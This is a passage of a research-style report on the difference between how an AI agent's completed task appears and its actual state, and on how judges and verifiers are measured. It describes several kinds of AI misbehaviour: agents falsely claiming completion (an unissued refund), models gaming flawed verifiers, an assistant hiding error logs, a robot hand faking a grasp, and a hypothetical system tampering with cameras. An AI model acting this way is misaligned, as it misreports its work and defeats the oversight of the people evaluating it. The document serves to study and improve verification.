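# Judging how a finished task looks versus checking what state it is in

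## The difference between how a result looks and what state it is in

When a robot, a language model or a software agent (a language model that uses tools to click buttons, call programs or send messages) finishes a task, a person or a program has to decide whether it succeeded. The evaluator usually sees only part of the result, such as a camera image, a screenshot or a closing message, and that part can look right while the result is wrong. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline's customer-service agent that tells a customer a $686 refund has gone to their card when the database holds no refund. An evaluator who reads only the message will mark the task as complete, while querying the database would show that the refund is missing.

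The *state* of a task is the set of facts that determine whether it succeeded, such as an object's position, a database record, a file's contents, or the truth of a claim. The *appearance* is the part of the result that an evaluator observes. A *judge* is a person or model that decides from the appearance whether the task succeeded. A *verifier* is any procedure that returns a verdict on a result, including a judge who reads the message or a script that queries the database. Usage varies, and *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) defines a verifier as a function of the user's goal and the agent's *trajectory*, the full record of what the agent observed and did during one attempt. The airline agent's message is a *false completion claim*, a statement that a task is done when the state shows it is not.

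### When different states look the same

Write the state as s and the appearance as o. The camera, the screenshot tool or the chat window then acts as a function that turns one into the other:

o = O(s)

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses this notation to study evaluators who see only part of what a system did. These evaluators can make mistakes because O can send several states to the same o. Suppose a refund exists in state s₁ but not in state s₂, and both states produce the same message. A judge who has only the message must give both states the same verdict, which is wrong for one of them. If 70% of the attempts that end in this message are successes, the best policy is to pass them all, which is wrong 30% of the time, and no judge restricted to the message can do better, however intelligent. This report calls a mistake that arises in this way a *hidden-state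 error*.

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated customer-support desk, took runs in which a scripted agent did everything correctly, and planted a single fault in copies of them. In 200 of the 300 faulty runs, the final reply was identical to the original. A judge model with 14 billion parameters, which read only the customer's request and the reply, flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults in these 200 runs, depending on the type. It flagged the clean originals exactly as often, so the difference between the two rates, which Mohammadi calls paired discrimination, was zero.

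The designer of an evaluation has some control over what the evaluator receives, and therefore over which facts are hidden from it. When Mohammadi gave the same model every step of each run and told it to check the steps one by one, it flagged all 200 of those faults and none of 100 clean runs. *Rewarding DINO* (2026), which trains a model to score robots from images, acknowledges that the model can give different states the same reward if their images are identical, but adds that its two cameras usually show the whole scene. With software, the evaluator often needs to see a file as well as the screen. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *VeriCUA* that a screen can show edited text, but the evaluator has to read the file to find out whether the edit was saved.

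### When the judge had the evidence and missed it

A judge can also be wrong when it has the decisive evidence. One of Mohammadi's planted faults added an invented promise to an otherwise correct reply. In one run the reply ended with "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although the record didn't mention a subscription. The step-checking judge had the whole record. It went through all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure, and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. Across 50 such faults, it caught all eight that were worded as an apology with a voucher, but only one of the 42 that used the other three wordings. *SOLE-R1* (2026) describes the same problem in robotics, where vision models that score a robot's progress mistook an object blocked from view for one that had been lifted, and a gripper near an object for a grasp.

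These are *missed-evidence errors*. A stronger model, a closer look or a better instruction may remove them, whereas a hidden-state error persists until the evaluator gets different evidence. In a further test, Mohammadi showed the judge every step, as before, but asked it only about the reply. Paired discrimination on the faults that left the reply unchanged fell from 1.00 to 0.69.

A single wrong verdict doesn't show whether the judge lacked information or misused what it had. To find out, one has to check whether a success could have looked the same. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) applies this test systematically to models that predict what an app will show next. It collects 800 pairs of situations on Android in which the current screen and the next action match but something out of sight, such as the clipboard's contents, differs. It also separates the two kinds of error mathematically.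 The paper studies models that predict rather than judge, but the same separation applies to judges.

### Why training on a verdict also trains whatever fools it

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward behaviour more frequent. The reward can come from a program, from people, or from a *reward model*, a trained model whose score serves as the reward. A common method compares attempts at the same task by subtracting the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If one of four attempts succeeds, one fails but gets past the verifier, and two fail and receive nothing, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the adjusted scores are +1, +1, −1 and −1, and training strengthens the false pass as much as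 the real success.

Lang and colleagues prove a general version for human feedback, assuming that O is a fixed function and that people score what they believe happened. Standard training then favours whatever looks best to the evaluators. If the resulting behaviour is not optimal, it must show *deceptive inflation*, *overjustification* or both. In deceptive inflation, evaluators overrate the behaviour more than they would overrate the optimal behaviour. In overjustification, the system does worse at the task in order to make a good impression. In their example, an assistant that installs software can send error messages where the user won't see them. If users take a log without error messages as a sign of success, the assistant learns to hide its errors. This can happen without any intention to deceive. Evaluators had already misread the movements of a simulated robot hand in 2017.

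The harm done by faulty verdicts depends heavily on their pattern. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained language models on long sums with a verifier sabotaged to pass any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models opened their answers with it and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but accuracy stalled below its normal level. When it was "python", they began to write imitation code with made-up outputs. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a sound verifier. When the verifier rejected correct answers or made random mistakes, this mostly just slowed learning.

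A low error rate before training is therefore weak reassurance. Egashira and colleagues saw a complete collapse even where the verifier at first passed very few wrong answers, because training made those answers common. The verifier flaws in their experiments were artificial, and real ones are messier, but the survey also records natural cases. In one, a model trained against a judge that unduly favored reasoning-style openers eventually produced "Thought Process:" as 94% of its outputs.

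### Four ways of checking

*State inspection* reads the state directly, for example by querying the database or parsing the saved file. *OpenComputer* (2026) builds its verifiers for desktop software this way, with routines that read an application's content, settings, history and files. This method can fail when the verifier reads the wrong thing, since a query can return a fact that is true but irrelevant to the task.

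A *test* runs a result, such as a program, on chosen inputs and checks whether it does what it should. This shows how the program actually behaves, but only on those inputs, so a program that passes can still fail on others.

A *trajectory audit* examines the record of an agent's attempt to find out how it reached its result. The record contains both observations and the agent's own claims, which deserve different weight. Sun and colleagues accept a file read or a screen captured after an action as confirmation that a requirement was met, but never the agent's completion message alone. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) instructs the auditor to treat every claim in the session as a hypothesis and try to refute it by running the finished work.

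*Adversarial checking* means deliberately trying to make a result or a verifier fail. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests verifiers on a reference solution, valid variants that they should accept, ordinary errors, and deliberate attacks such as fabricated signs of success. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) argues for doing this before training starts, when a bug such as accepting the first number in a response is still easy to fix.

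These methods can work together. The prompt in *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026) tells a verifier to check visible conditions in screenshots and hidden ones through files or the command line. The verifier must also count anything it can't verify as a failure, which protects against false passes but rejects some good work.

Appearance still matters when it is part of the request. If someone asks for a slide with a pleasing layout, a file that contains all the right text and images may still display them on top of one another. A rendered image is the proper evidence for the layout, because the file's state matters here only insofar as it affects what the viewer sees. Many tasks involve both kinds of requirement, as when a slide must look good and contain the correct sales figures.

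### Measuring how often a verdict is wrong

The usual measures compare a judge's verdicts with a reference, such as an expert's label or an inspection of the result's state. For example, a judge might pass 180 of 200 successful attempts and 80 of 800 failed ones.

The *false positive rate* is the share of failed attempts that the judge passes: 80 of 800, or 10%. The *false negative rate* is the share of successful attempts that it fails: 20 of 200, also 10%. (*Recall*, the share of successes that it passes, is therefore 90%.) *Precision* is the share of passed attempts that really succeeded. Here the judge passes 260 attempts and 180 of them are real:

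precision = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 69%

A judge that gets nine in ten right on successes and nine in ten right on failures is thus wrong about nearly a third of what it passes. The reason is that failures outnumber successes four to one, so a small slice of them is still a lot of attempts. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, give the same formula for medical tests, where a positive result means less when the disease is rare. With the judge held fixed, precision falls quickly as successes get rarer:

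| Attempts that succeed | Real successes passed, per 1,000 | Failures passed, per 1,000 | Precision | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% | 0.80 |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% | 0.72 |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% | 0.43 |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% | 0.14 |

The lower rows resemble hard tasks or early training, when a system rarely succeeds and its developers most need to detect its successes. Figures near 69% do occur. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared automatic judges of web agents with expert labels and found none with precision above 70%. It warns that an agent trained on the attempts these judges passed would learn from many wrong ones. The rule-based checks that came with the tasks erred in the other direction, missing about 44% of successful attempts (55.9% recall).

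If a judge returns a score, changing the threshold for a pass can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. On the same benchmark, *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports precision of 77–89% and recall of 35–65% for language-model judges, compared with 65.3% precision and 88.0% recall for a small decision model at a threshold of 0.5.

*Balanced accuracy* averages the judge's success rate on the two classes, here (90% + 90%) / 2 = 90%, and it stays at 90% in every row of the table. A judge that marks every attempt as a failure has a plain accuracy of 80% when a fifth of attempts succeed, but its balanced accuracy is 50%. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends the measure for choosing between judges because it tracks how well a judge preserves differences between systems. That depends on the recall minus the false positive rate, which is 0.8 for the judge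 in the table. If one system truly succeeds 30% of the time and another 20%, that judge will report 34% and 26%, shrinking the gap from ten points to eight.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. It doesn't depend on a choice of threshold, and a value of 0.5 is chance while 1 is perfect. If two successes score 0.9 and 0.6 and two failures score 0.7 and 0.2, the success scores higher in three of the four success-failure pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

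*Cohen's kappa* measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. In *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) work through a hypothetical case in which two obstetricians agree on 85% of fetal heart traces. Given how often each calls a trace abnormal, they would agree on 52% by chance, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.69. Kappa suits comparisons between human labellers, where neither set of labels is assumed to be correct. Its drawback for grading a judge is that it can change even when the judge's two error rates don't, as in the table's last column, where it drops from 0.80 to 0.14.

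## A robot hand that only seemed to hold the object

The simulated robot hand that evaluators misread in 2017 came from a joint project of the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind. The researchers wanted to train systems to do things that people can recognise but can't easily define in code, such as a backflip. They had people choose between short videos and learned the reward from those choices. Developers later used the same basic approach to train chatbots, so its weaknesses matter beyond robotics.

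### How choices between clips became a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe the procedure. A person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long. They pick the better one, declare a tie, or answer "can't tell", in which case the researchers discard the pair. The reward model assigns a number to each moment of a clip. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals for the two clips, the model predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability

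P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the totals are 2 and 1, for example, the model predicts that people will choose the first clip 73% of the time. Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible, and reinforcement learning then uses the model's scores as the reward. As the behaviour changes, people compare new clips and the model keeps learning from their choices. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the backflip took about 900 choices and less than an hour of a person's time.

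The formula has no term for what actually happened in a clip. In the paper's robot tasks, people saw only video, while the reward model received numerical readings from the simulator. But the model learned to predict people's choices, so it would give a high reward to any readings that usually went with their approval, whether or not that approval was deserved. A verifier with access to the state can therefore still reproduce the mistakes of people who judged by appearance.

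The researchers did consider what people couldn't see. The standard versions of the robot tasks penalise large torques (twisting forces at the joints), but Christiano and colleagues dropped this penalty because torque is invisible on video. They told evaluators to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip", and expected many "can't tell" answers for a pendulum that had moved off the screen. These precautions work when somebody notices that evidence is missing, but an evaluator who sees a hand that appears to be holding a ball has little reason to answer "can't tell".

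### What happened with the hand

OpenAI reported that a robot meant to grasp items learned to place its hand between the camera and an object, which looked like a grasp on screen. A basic camera projects a point at sideways position X and distance Z to the image position fX/Z, where f depends on the lens. A fingertip 10 centimetres off the camera's axis and one metre away therefore appears at the same spot in the image as a ball 20 centimetres off the axis and two metres away, so the two seem to touch even though they are about a metre apart.

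*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems surprised their makers, attributes the failure to this single viewpoint. A vision model judging the same clip would have seen the same image.

To address this, OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for people to estimate depth. In the notation of the previous section, this changed O, the function that turns states into appearances, but not the people or the learning algorithm. It's unclear whether the original clips already contained usable clues, such as the hand's apparent size or an object that stayed put when the hand moved. If they did, some of the wrong choices were missed-evidence errors rather than hidden-state errors, and the lines helped people use clues that were already there.

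More choices alone would probably not have been enough. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's account of the project, describes a different failure, in the video game Pong. When people stopped giving feedback early in training, the reward model overestimated the value of situations it had no feedback on, and the system learned to hit the ball back and forth endlessly instead of trying to win. Continued feedback can correct this because anyone watching can see that nobody is scoring. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) recommends additional feedback for such problems in general, but with the hand it would help only if the people giving it could see the gap between the hand and the object.

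The episode is well known but thinly documented. OpenAI published a short passage and an animation, but didn't report how many people the hand fooled, how often, or how many real grasps the system made before and after the lines were added. Krakovna and colleagues credit the 2017 paper, but neither its text nor DeepMind's account mentions a grasping task. Dharna and colleagues gathered new first-hand testimony for 16 of their 26 anecdotes, but for this one they list OpenAI's post as the source. The case is good evidence that this kind of failure can happen, but we can infer almost nothing from it about how common the failure is.

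### What training favours when people see only part of the result

The theory of Lang and colleagues explains why a better learning algorithm wouldn't have fixed this. Let G be the true value of an attempt, and G_obs the value that evaluators expect it to have after seeing the appearance. They arrive at G_obs by averaging over everything that might have happened, weighted by how likely they think each possibility is. An attempt can then have one of two errors:

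overestimation: E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)
underestimation: E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

Averaging over many attempts gives a behaviour's true value J, its apparent value J_obs, and its average errors. These averages define the two failures from the previous section exactly. Compared with the behaviour that has the highest J, deceptive inflation raises both the average overestimation and J_obs, while overjustification lowers both the average underestimation and J.

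A short proof shows that at least one of them must occur. By definition, J_obs − J equals the average overestimation minus the average underestimation. Standard training maximises J_obs. If it settles on a behaviour that looks better than the best one but is really worse, J_obs − J must be larger for that behaviour than for the best one. This requires more overestimation, which is deceptive inflation, or less underestimation, which is overjustification.

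Their software-installing assistant first installs a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and then tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for running calculations on graphics cards. It earns 10 points if CUDA installs and loses 5 if it fails. The assistant can add an instruction that suppresses error messages, and the evaluators read only the log. The example leaves three quantities open, so this calculation assumes that CUDA installs successfully half the time, that hiding a failure loses 5 extra points, and that evaluators who see only the driver's success message think there is a 20% chance that the assistant hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried to install CUDA.

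| State: what happened after the driver was in place | Appearance: what the log shows | True value | Value to evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Driver success, CUDA success | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error logged | Driver success, CUDA error | −4 | −4 |
| Assistant stopped without trying CUDA | Driver success | 1 | −1 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | Driver success | −9 | −1 |

The last two rows have the same log, so evaluators must give them the same value, 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−9) = −1. An assistant that logs its errors earns 11 half the time and −4 the other half, an average of 3.5, and evaluators value it correctly. One that hides its errors is worth 1 on average, but evaluators value it at 5. Training therefore selects the assistant that hides its errors. The hovering hand resembles the last row, except that its evaluators apparently took it for a full success.

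Evaluators can prevent this by being more suspicious. Once they put the chance of a hidden failure above 50%, they rate a suspiciously short log below one that shows an error. But suspicion can also lead the assistant to do unnecessary work. Suppose they put the chance at 60%, and CUDA now installs successfully only 30% of the time. The assistant should stop after installing the driver, which is worth 1, because trying CUDA with full logging is worth only 0.5 on average. But stopping leaves the same log as a hidden failure, and the evaluators value that log at −5. Training therefore favours the pointless attempt, because its log shows that nothing was hidden. This is overjustification, which Lang and colleagues compare to a PhD student spending the whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

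In simulations of the CUDA example, the learned behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted. This confirms the calculation, but the evaluators were simulated, and real people don't compute expected values so precisely. The theory also assumes that evaluators don't know how the system tends to behave. If they knew this exactly and reasoned perfectly, apparent and true value would be equal on average. Real evaluators are somewhere in between, and people who have seen the hand only appear to hold the object will presumably check for this next time.

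The paper also tests a remedy in which the learning algorithm is told what the evaluators believe when they see each log. In four simulated settings where ordinary training failed, this produced the best behaviour in three, although the authors attribute one of those results to luck. It failed in the fourth, again because the log hid part of the state. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages, so the algorithm cannot learn from any number of comparisons how the evaluators would value each case.

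### A diamond that is always on camera

The white lines worked on a hand that could move around a scene but couldn't interfere with the camera. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that could interfere with it. The system protects a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. One part, the predictor, takes the camera's recent video and a possible plan of action and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate these predicted videos, a model learns their ratings, and the system searches for plans that rate highly.

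Some plans keep the diamond safe. Others let it disappear but put a convincing fake on the pedestal, or alter the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. The predicted video looks the same in every case, and the plans may be too complicated for anyone to follow. Here the search can find a plan that only appears to succeed before anyone has carried it out, and a person who checks every prediction carefully may still approve it.

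The natural reply is to install more sensors. With two sensors, a state s appears as the pair (O₁(s), O₂(s)), and two states look alike only if they match on both. An extra sensor can therefore split a group of look-alike states but never merge two groups. The following example adds a scale and a probe that distinguishes diamond from glass by how well the stone conducts heat.

| State | Camera | Scale | Heat probe |
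|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place | Diamond | Correct weight | Diamond |
| Diamond gone, picture in front of the camera | Diamond | No weight | Nothing there |
| Glass copy of the same weight | Diamond | Correct weight | Glass |
| Diamond gone, all three signals faked | Diamond | Correct weight | Diamond |

The scale rules out the picture and the probe rules out the glass, but the last row still matches the first. A fourth sensor would help only if the system couldn't fake that one too. The evaluator only needs to separate successes from failures, not distinguish every possible state, so a few well-chosen sensors may be enough for many tasks. The remaining false successes need to be hard to produce, because training or search will tend to find the easy ones.

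For a robot hand, this is often worthwhile. In 2017, a second camera at the side would have shown the gap between the hand and the object. A later robot hand, described in OpenAI's *learning dexterity*, used three cameras "to resolve ambiguities and occlusion", and during development its makers also tested it on objects with motion sensors inside. Those cameras located the object rather than judging whether the hand had succeeded, but extra viewpoints help with both tasks for the same geometric reason.

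Christiano and colleagues agree that independent sensors are worth having but object to relying on them. A sufficiently capable system might defeat any particular set, and they want a method that works even in the worst case. They also think it dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is guarding it. The first objection matters little for a robot that can't touch its cameras, but much more for a system that plans in ways its owners can't follow and controls the building where the sensors are.

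One variation is to keep a sensor out of training and use it only as a check. *some hacky elk ideas*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, suggests that this works best when training has ignored a whole type of data and faking that data takes work unrelated to faking the rest. In the table, this would mean that a system trained to produce good camera and scale readings had no reason to learn to fake the heat probe's readings. The protection weakens if developers use the probe's readings to choose which system to keep, since this selects for systems that pass the check.

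### Asking the system what it knows

ARC's preferred approach starts from the fact that the predictor must somehow represent the tampering to predict what the altered camera will show. If people could ask the predictor whether the diamond is really there and get a truthful answer, they wouldn't need a sensor for every trick. Getting that answer is the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK.

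The obvious method is to add a component called a reporter, which answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations, and to train it on cases where people know the truth. But two very different reporters would pass this training. A *direct translator* reports what the predictor has computed about the diamond. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the plan, and gives that as its answer. The two agree whenever people can tell what happened and differ when people can't, which is when a reporter is needed. If the people who label the examples make mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces those mistakes.

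Under some proposals, people would look for training examples that separate the two. A person could run the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. This would penalise a reporter that copies an ordinary observer, but one that simulates a very thorough observer would still pass, and would miss tricks that rely on physics nobody understands. AI assistants could extend people's understanding, but explaining everything the predictor has learned might take far more computing power than training it did. People could instead adopt whatever model of the world makes the best predictions, but that model might contain nothing they would recognise as a "diamond".

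Other proposals penalise the human simulator for how it works. Simulating a person's reasoning seems more complicated than looking up an answer, so training could favour simple reporters. But looking up an answer requires translating what the predictor knows, which gets harder as the predictor grows, while the person being simulated stays the same. Training could also favour reporters that answer early in the predictor's calculation, before it has worked out the final video. This fails if a thief alters the camera first and decides later whether to steal the diamond, because what people will believe is then settled before what is true. Checking answers across many similar situations looks more promising, since a human simulator might report tampering only where it is visible. But the simulator might learn to keep its answers consistent, although the authors say their argument for this is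 far from watertight.

Christiano and colleagues deliberately reject a proposal as soon as they can describe one plausible case where it fails, so these failures are weak evidence of how often a reporter trained in practice would mislead people. Christiano put the chance that there is a solution that works even in the worst case at perhaps 50%.

Lang and colleagues still called the problem unsolved in 2024. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* outlines the center's later approach, which tries to distinguish predictions in which the diamond really stays from those in which someone tampers with the cameras by looking for differences in how the model arrives at them. Friedl (2026) formalizes the problem mathematically using causal influence diagrams, which map how an agent's decisions, information and goals affect one another.

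## Vision models that judge whether a robot succeeded

People scored the clips of the 2017 robot hand, but robotics laboratories now often give this job to a *vision-language model*, which takes images and text and replies in text. The model receives the robot's instruction and a recording of the attempt, and judges whether the attempt succeeded. It relies on appearance alone because it doesn't receive the object's measured position or the force on the gripper. The laboratory may then use the answer as a reward or to compare robots, choose recordings for training, or tell the robot to try again.

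### What human scoring costs

A robot's *policy* is the program, usually a trained model, that chooses its movements. Researchers typically compare policies on 20 to 30 real trials each, which Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026), in *FailBench*, consider too few to tell policies apart with confidence. If a policy succeeds half the time, the standard error over 25 trials is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 25), or 10 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 20 points either way. Researchers would need roughly 190 trials of each policy for the gap between a 50% and a 60% success rate to equal its margin of error.

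Larger human evaluations take a lot of organising. RoboArena, a shared testing project, compared seven policies over 600 attempts, with evaluators at seven institutions who didn't know which policy they were watching. Someone also has to put the objects back after each attempt and make sure the robot doesn't break anything. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, avoid much of this work with a *world model*, which generates video of what the cameras would show if the robot moved in a given way. In each round of training, they recorded 50 real attempts per type of task and generated 500 more. Nobody had to reset objects after the generated attempts, so the main job left was scoring, which they also gave to a model.

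*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) presents an open judge model that takes about a quarter of a second per attempt on one high-end graphics processor and costs $0.19 per thousand verdicts, excluding the cost of handling the video and running the service. At this speed, it could score a catalogue of 68,555 public recordings in about five hours. A person would need about three months of full-time work to watch all 501 hours of them at normal speed.

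### How often the judges are right

Developers have often tested these judges on data from a single robot or laboratory, or not at all. According to Navasardyan and colleagues, AutoEval, which tests robots without human supervision, compared its overall results with human evaluation but didn't check its success classifier separately. Another project, WorldGym, measured a balanced accuracy of 0.89 for OpenAI's GPT-4o on recordings of one type of robot, then used the model to judge generated video.

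FailBench tests judges more widely, on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of them real and two simulated. The outcome labels come from the original collectors. About three quarters of the 1,176 failures were accidental. People staged the rest or made them from successful recordings, for instance by editing the robot's path. The researchers inspected about a quarter of the clips by hand and replaced those with wrong or ambiguous labels, so the collection is probably a little cleaner than what a laboratory would ordinarily record.

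The 13 models tested include six general-purpose ones, two trained for robot work, and five built to detect robot failures. The main score is balanced accuracy, averaged over the 13 sources that contain both successes and failures, so guessing earns 0.50. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did best with 0.77, getting about one verdict in four wrong. Gemma-4-31B, an open model also from Google, followed at 0.75. GPT-4o scored 0.69, well below the 0.89 from WorldGym's single source.

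All five specialised detectors scored below the general model that their developers had started from, although for two of them the gap was negligible. One of the five, RoboFAC-7B, has a published accuracy of 80.6%, but about 80% of the attempts in its original test were failures. On 60 clips from the same source, it labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures. At those rates, it would score 81% on the original test (0.797 × 1 + 0.203 × 0.067) while barely distinguishing successes from failures.

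### Why contact is harder to judge than motion

The scores vary widely between sources. Gemma reached 0.95 on a set of ordinary tabletop tasks. On recordings of an arm fitting parts into an assembly board, no model exceeded 0.60 in the main comparison, and the average was 0.52. With only 124 assembly clips, a score of 0.60 has a margin of error of about nine points and is hard to distinguish from guessing. Gemma reached 0.65 in a later run, after the researchers blacked out the irrelevant parts of the picture.

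Navasardyan and colleagues explain this by the kind of evidence each task requires. If a robot picks up the wrong object, the mistake is large and stays in view. The evidence that a peg is fully seated may cover a few dozen pixels in a picture framed to show the whole workspace. In the simulation used in *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a folded T-shirt that is two centimetres out of line is off by only about eight pixels. At the same scale, a peg that stops two millimetres short would be off by less than one pixel. A success and a failure can then produce almost the same image, which leads to hidden-state errors.

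Adding cameras doesn't always solve this. Each assembly clip had two outside views and one from the robot's wrist, yet the judges did little better than chance. A third view helps when one object blocks another or when depth is unclear, as with the 2017 hand, but it may not show a gap of a millimetre. Four of the 14 sources also recorded force or sound, which might reveal a peg clicking into place, but the judges received only images.

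The explanation is plausible, though the evidence for it is informal. The researchers read a small share of the errors without a fixed procedure and didn't label the clips by whether the outcome depended on motion or contact. They also suggest that judging the assembly board may require knowledge of that particular board, which would make it hard for reasons unrelated to what the clips show.

### Doubt that ends in a pass

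Many errors happened even though the decisive evidence was in the picture. Gemma writes out its reasoning before answering, and Navasardyan and colleagues found that this reasoning often identified the uncertain point, but Gemma passed the attempt anyway. When a toy was left at the mouth of a drawer, the reasoning included the question "Is it in the drawer or just at the drawer?" but never settled it. After a failed stacking attempt, the reasoning included the question of whether there was any reason to believe the robot had failed. Gemma answered no and passed the attempt. It treated success as the default and required proof only of failure.

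In another clip, a robot drops an apple before reaching a bowl, and the bowl is empty in every later frame. Gemma wrote that the apple was clearly visible inside. In a third clip, grapes appear to be between the gripper's fingers from one camera, but two other cameras show them still on the table. Gemma received all three views and reported that the robot was holding the grapes. This is the same illusion as in 2017, but this time the input included the images needed to correct it.

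In a set of 30 failed kitchen attempts, Gemini 3 Flash recognised 12 as failures in the main comparison and 17 in a later run, so its false positive rate on these clips was roughly 43% to 60%. Gemma's reasoning was longer when it answered wrongly, averaging 1,868 characters compared with 1,464 for right answers, so short reasoning doesn't explain the errors. But hard clips would presumably lead to longer reasoning anyway, so the difference doesn't show whether a bigger reasoning budget would help.

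Some judges are instead biased toward failure. RoboFAC-7B and one other specialised detector classified nearly everything as a failure, and Chen found that RoboJev often underestimated the probability of success on unfamiliar robots. A laboratory has to test its judge on its own recordings to find out which way the judge is biased.

### Cropping the picture and polling three models

If the judge has the evidence but overlooks it, directing it to the right place should help. Navasardyan and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash four frames and the instruction, but not the outcome, and asked it to draw a rectangle around the region that would show whether the robot had succeeded. They then cropped the recordings from the fixed cameras to this rectangle and had the same model judge them as before. Its balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts and made 160 correct ones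 wrong, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance. Accuracy rose by almost 11 points on one simulated source but fell by 4.5 on a source with robots moving items between bins. On the assembly clips, it rose only from 0.567 to 0.591.

A variation on this experiment helps explain the improvement. With Gemma as the judge and Gemini choosing the rectangle, the score was 0.768 for full frames, 0.787 for cropped frames, and 0.784 for full frames with everything outside the rectangle painted black. Painting over part of a picture can't add information, so most of the gain must have come from fewer missed-evidence errors, in which the judge fails to use what is already in the picture.

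The other obvious remedy is voting, which should correct some errors because the models often erred on different clips. If the errors of three judges with scores of 0.77, 0.75 and 0.69 were independent, a majority vote would be right about 83% of the time. The vote of the three strongest models scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone, and cost about three times as much. On the assembly clips it scored only 0.55. The shortfall from 83% means that the models share many mistakes, as one would expect if some clips don't show the outcome clearly.

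### Whether newer models do better

FailBench doesn't include the strongest models of late 2026, but Chen tested several of them against RoboJev, a 27-billion-parameter model trained on 52,598 recorded attempts. One test used 268 attempts by the SO-101, a cheap robot arm that also appears in RoboJev's training data. The other used 459 attempts from combinations of laboratory, robot and camera that were not in that data.

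| Judge | Images it received | Balanced accuracy, SO-101 | Balanced accuracy, unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 10, plus final views from other cameras where available | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| The same model before robot training | As above | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 91.9% | 73.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 | 92.5% | 74.4% |

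The robot training improved RoboJev where the test resembled the training data and made no clear difference elsewhere. The general models got only four images each, so the table may understate what they can do. They also scored 14 to 18 points lower on the second test than on the first, a drop about as large as RoboJev's, which suggests that the second test is harder for any judge.

Models do seem to have improved on the SO-101. The recordings come from ArmnetBench, a public collection from which Navasardyan and colleagues also drew clips. Their best score on it was 0.78 in the main comparison and 0.83 in a later run, where they blacked out irrelevant parts of the picture. Any comparison with their results is loose, because they used only the most successful policy's attempts and dropped borderline cases. In the unfamiliar settings, the newest models are still wrong more than a fifth of the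 time, much like the best models in FailBench.

Vision models can judge some contact tasks well. Chen held back two SO-101 tasks from RoboJev's training, unclipping a cable and putting a ring over a peg. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol judged both with a combined balanced accuracy of 96%. A ring that is over a peg looks quite different from one that isn't, so the difficulty seems to depend on how visible the result is, whatever the type of task.

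For a third test, a person labelled 200 videos that hobbyists and researchers had uploaded, but couldn't tell what had happened in 65 of them. The leading models were right on 93% to 94% of the clear ones. A laboratory that asks a model for a plain yes or no will get an answer for every video, including those a person couldn't judge.

### Three misjudged clips and a stricter threshold

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) examines errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained on robot data to estimate progress, among other things. The model scored attempts from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). It gave a 5 to a clip in which the gripper slips to the side of a drawer handle and the drawer stays shut, but a 2 to a clip in which the robot opens the drawer. It also gave a 5 to a third clip, in which a toy monkey hangs above the towel where the robot should have put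 it.

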